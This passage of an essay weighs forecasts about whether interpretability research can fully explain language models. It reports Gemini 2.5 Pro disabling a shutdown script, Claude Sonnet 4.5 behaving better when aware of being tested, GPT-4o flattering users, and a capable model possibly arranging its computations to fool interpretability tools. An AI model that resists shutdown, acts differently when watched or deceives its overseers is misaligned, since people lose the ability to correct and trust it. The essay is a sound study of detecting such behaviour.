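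He hopes the next step will be an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model about as large as GPT-2 small. Patterns found there would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. In effect, he forecasts increasing returns, with each interpretable model making the next one easier to build.

However, the trend compares different kinds of network, since the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model and the small circuits came from models trained to have them. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. His forecast would look less plausible if years of work on sparse training failed to produce the interpretable GPT-1, or if circuits grew large again under stricter tests. Drori already suspects that a more faithful circuit for choosing a pronoun would have around 100 parts, which hints at the second problem.

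A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change the answer, so it still involves all that detail. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods, but then it isn't clear how his goal differs from the pragmatic one.

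### Judging by results on a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose the pragmatic goal in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. It listed several obstacles:

- Dictionaries leave a significant error that shows no signs of going away.
- Models compensate for parts that researchers switch off, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
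- Models now work over many turns and use outside tools, and each token they pick at random affects what follows, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no signs of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. It calls this approach one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

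In the new approach, a project starts from something that would help make very capable AI safe. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", a test on current models that would change their minds about whether they were making progress. For example, they might try to find a goal that colleagues secretly trained into a model, or the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. They try the simplest methods first.

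Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read what it writes. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They explained the behaviour without analysing any of the network's parts.

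The team's main example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction they suppressed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

A proxy task can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception. The team also concedes that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should keep doing it, but expects too many to choose it because most of them enjoy it.

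DeepMind's team and Gao disagree most clearly about what counts as progress. The team thinks even ambitious work should have to show results on practical tasks, a standard by which coverage could rise for years without counting as progress. The Sonnet 4.5 result barely counts by Gao's standard, because it explained almost nothing. The team's position would weaken if a detailed explanation beat simple methods on one of its own tasks, an outcome the team says it would welcome.

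### What the remainder could hide

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued earlier in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He used to think it could, in the hope that a deceptive model's internal processing would be much harder to fake than its answers.

Nanda accepts that a model's internal calculations are harder to fake than its outputs, but thinks researchers have no reliable way to read them. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to show that they haven't missed one, and he asks whether that would take explaining 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its calculations so that researchers using interpretability tools misread them. He is more hopeful about finding evidence that a model is deceptive, since one good example would be enough.

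How much incomplete coverage matters depends on where a deceptive mechanism would be. Nanda thinks models have some tidy structure and a long tail of odd rules and special cases. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the tidy part, but he isn't sure. If he is right, researchers could find most of what matters well before they reach full coverage.

Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose tests of a model's behaviour miss 10% of dangerous models, and an interpretability check catches half of the dangerous models it examines. If the two fail independently, 5% get through both. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. That would take seven such checks on top of the behaviour tests, all failing independently. If the checks tend to miss the same models, adding more of them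 helps little.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. But Nanda is pessimistic only about research by people, and he says he can't reason well about what huge numbers of AIs doing research might achieve.

Forecasts that assume AI systems will do much of the research vary widely. In one such scenario, *AI 2040*, interpretability begins to clearly outperform watching how models behave only in 2035, at the end of Amodei's window. One critic found this far too slow. The scenario also has AI replacing about half of American labour by 2033, and the critic argued that AI that capable should have transformed interpretability sooner. The critic expected 4 to 80 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's whole history.

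Even the upper figure might not bring full coverage close, so a forecaster could be right about the speed of research and wrong about coverage. If progress means the number of explanations, the total would grow to between 5 and 81 times its present size. In the earlier illustration, that growth would shrink the unexplained remainder by only 15% to 36% with an exponent of 0.1, but by 80% to 99% with an exponent of 1.

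### Can an explanation be short enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to mechanistic interpretability itself. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and that people often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

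Their main argument is that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation also leaves out the rare cases, which is where the risks often are.

This is a strong argument against any explanation of a whole model short enough for one person to hold in mind, but it doesn't rule out a very long reference work in which people look up what they need. A billion features with a description of 100 characters each would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. One person reading full time would need about 500 years to finish it, so software would have to do the searching. The descriptions would still leave out how the features interact.

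The point about rare cases has better support, since the handmade circuit for the names task missed most of GPT-2 small's errors.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. Other examples include the misleading BERT units, the partial explanation of Chinchilla (which took months) and DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that people should plan as if the approach will fail.

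The failure of saliency maps is weak evidence about circuits, because these maps show which parts of an input matter, not how a network uses them. The field is also young. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier debate, a sceptic complained that work at the time failed to explain much of models' performance, but thought it hard to be confident that a new field wouldn't work.

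In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He adds that interpretability has already improved AI. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer.

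Neural networks are easier to experiment on than animals, since researchers can record and change anything they like in a network. But even perfect access doesn't make a complete explanation any shorter. Biologists have made great progress without completely explaining any animal.

Potts concedes the point about safety, where he had no success story to offer in August 2025. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively that year, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, they did not use circuit analysis. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses the incident to argue for looking inside models, since OpenAI's tests had failed to reveal the problem before release. The incident shows that better tests are needed, but it does not show that interpretability could have provided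 one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with a top-down method, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. The later work on Sonnet 4.5 partly supports both sides. Studying the model's internals was clearly useful, but the tool that worked was a direction of the kind used in representation engineering, which didn't require tracing a mechanism.

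The sceptics' case would be much weaker if researchers explained an ordinary language model well enough to predict both its usual answers and its rare mistakes.

### Markets and money

Prediction markets offer little help, because few people have traded on full coverage and the questions are awkwardly set up. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, with eight traders. Despite the title, that figure is the implied probability that the question will resolve to "yes", not the share of GPT-2 explained so far. It resolves to "yes" only when researchers broadly agree that they fully understand the original 2019 model across a wide range of tasks. It has no deadline, so a bet against it may never be settled.

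A more popular Manifold question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, is whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, will decide the outcome. A stored fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, and neither would a map of space or a statistical method that was already known. In May 2026, the market had 789 traders and its probability of a yes was 26%.

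One discovery would be enough for a "yes", so the question does not measure coverage. But it raises the concern that researchers may have explained mainly the steps that older programs could already perform, and little of what lets a language model hold a conversation. Percentages can obscure this difference. A "no" would be consistent with this concern, although it would also reflect one person's judgement of what is new.

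Nanda posted a narrower question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, about whether SAEs or similar methods would beat simpler ones on a practical task within a year. At one point, forecasters put the probability at 63%. DeepMind's results in March 2025 disappointed those who had expected SAEs to beat simpler methods.

Investors have become much more optimistic. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the backers of its April 2025 funding round. By February 2026, the company had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying the company for $5 billion or more. The Information's *The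 Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, also names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, which matter because OpenAI had considered buying one of the assessors.

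This investment is better evidence that people expect interpretability to be useful than that they expect full coverage, because a company can sell a tool that finds faults or steers a model without explaining the rest of it. The people making the most hopeful statements also have a stake in them. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that deeply understanding a language model is "very, very possible", after admitting that he was very biased. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

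### How the predictions have fared

Only a few predictions are specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar features and circuits form in different networks (Olah and colleagues) | 2020 | No date | Partly true; many neurons and heads don't recur |
| Classifiers built on SAE entries cope better with new kinds of prompt (DeepMind's team) | By early 2025 | Tested by March 2025 | Mostly false |
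| Interpretability becomes a key part of testing the most capable models (Amodei) | April 2025 | No date | Partly true; Anthropic used it in its audit of Sonnet 4.5 |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (Anthropic's goal) | April 2025 | 2027 | Open, with published results well short |
| Interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI (Amodei) | April 2025 | 2030–2035 | Open |
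| Mechanistic interpretability will not work out (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | May 2025 | No date | Open, and hard to prove wrong |

This record is too short to show which side forecasts better. The clearest failed forecast came from researchers who expected too much of SAEs, and they changed their plans in response. The sceptics were right to expect disappointing results from SAEs, but their claim that the field had produced almost nothing looks too strong after the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

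None of these predictions includes a coverage percentage. A forecast that could settle the dispute would specify a model, a measure and a date. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028 researchers will replace the activations of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small with activations simulated from written descriptions, and that the resulting model will keep a compute-equivalent of at least 50%. Optimists and sceptics would probably give it very different odds, and everyone could check who was right.
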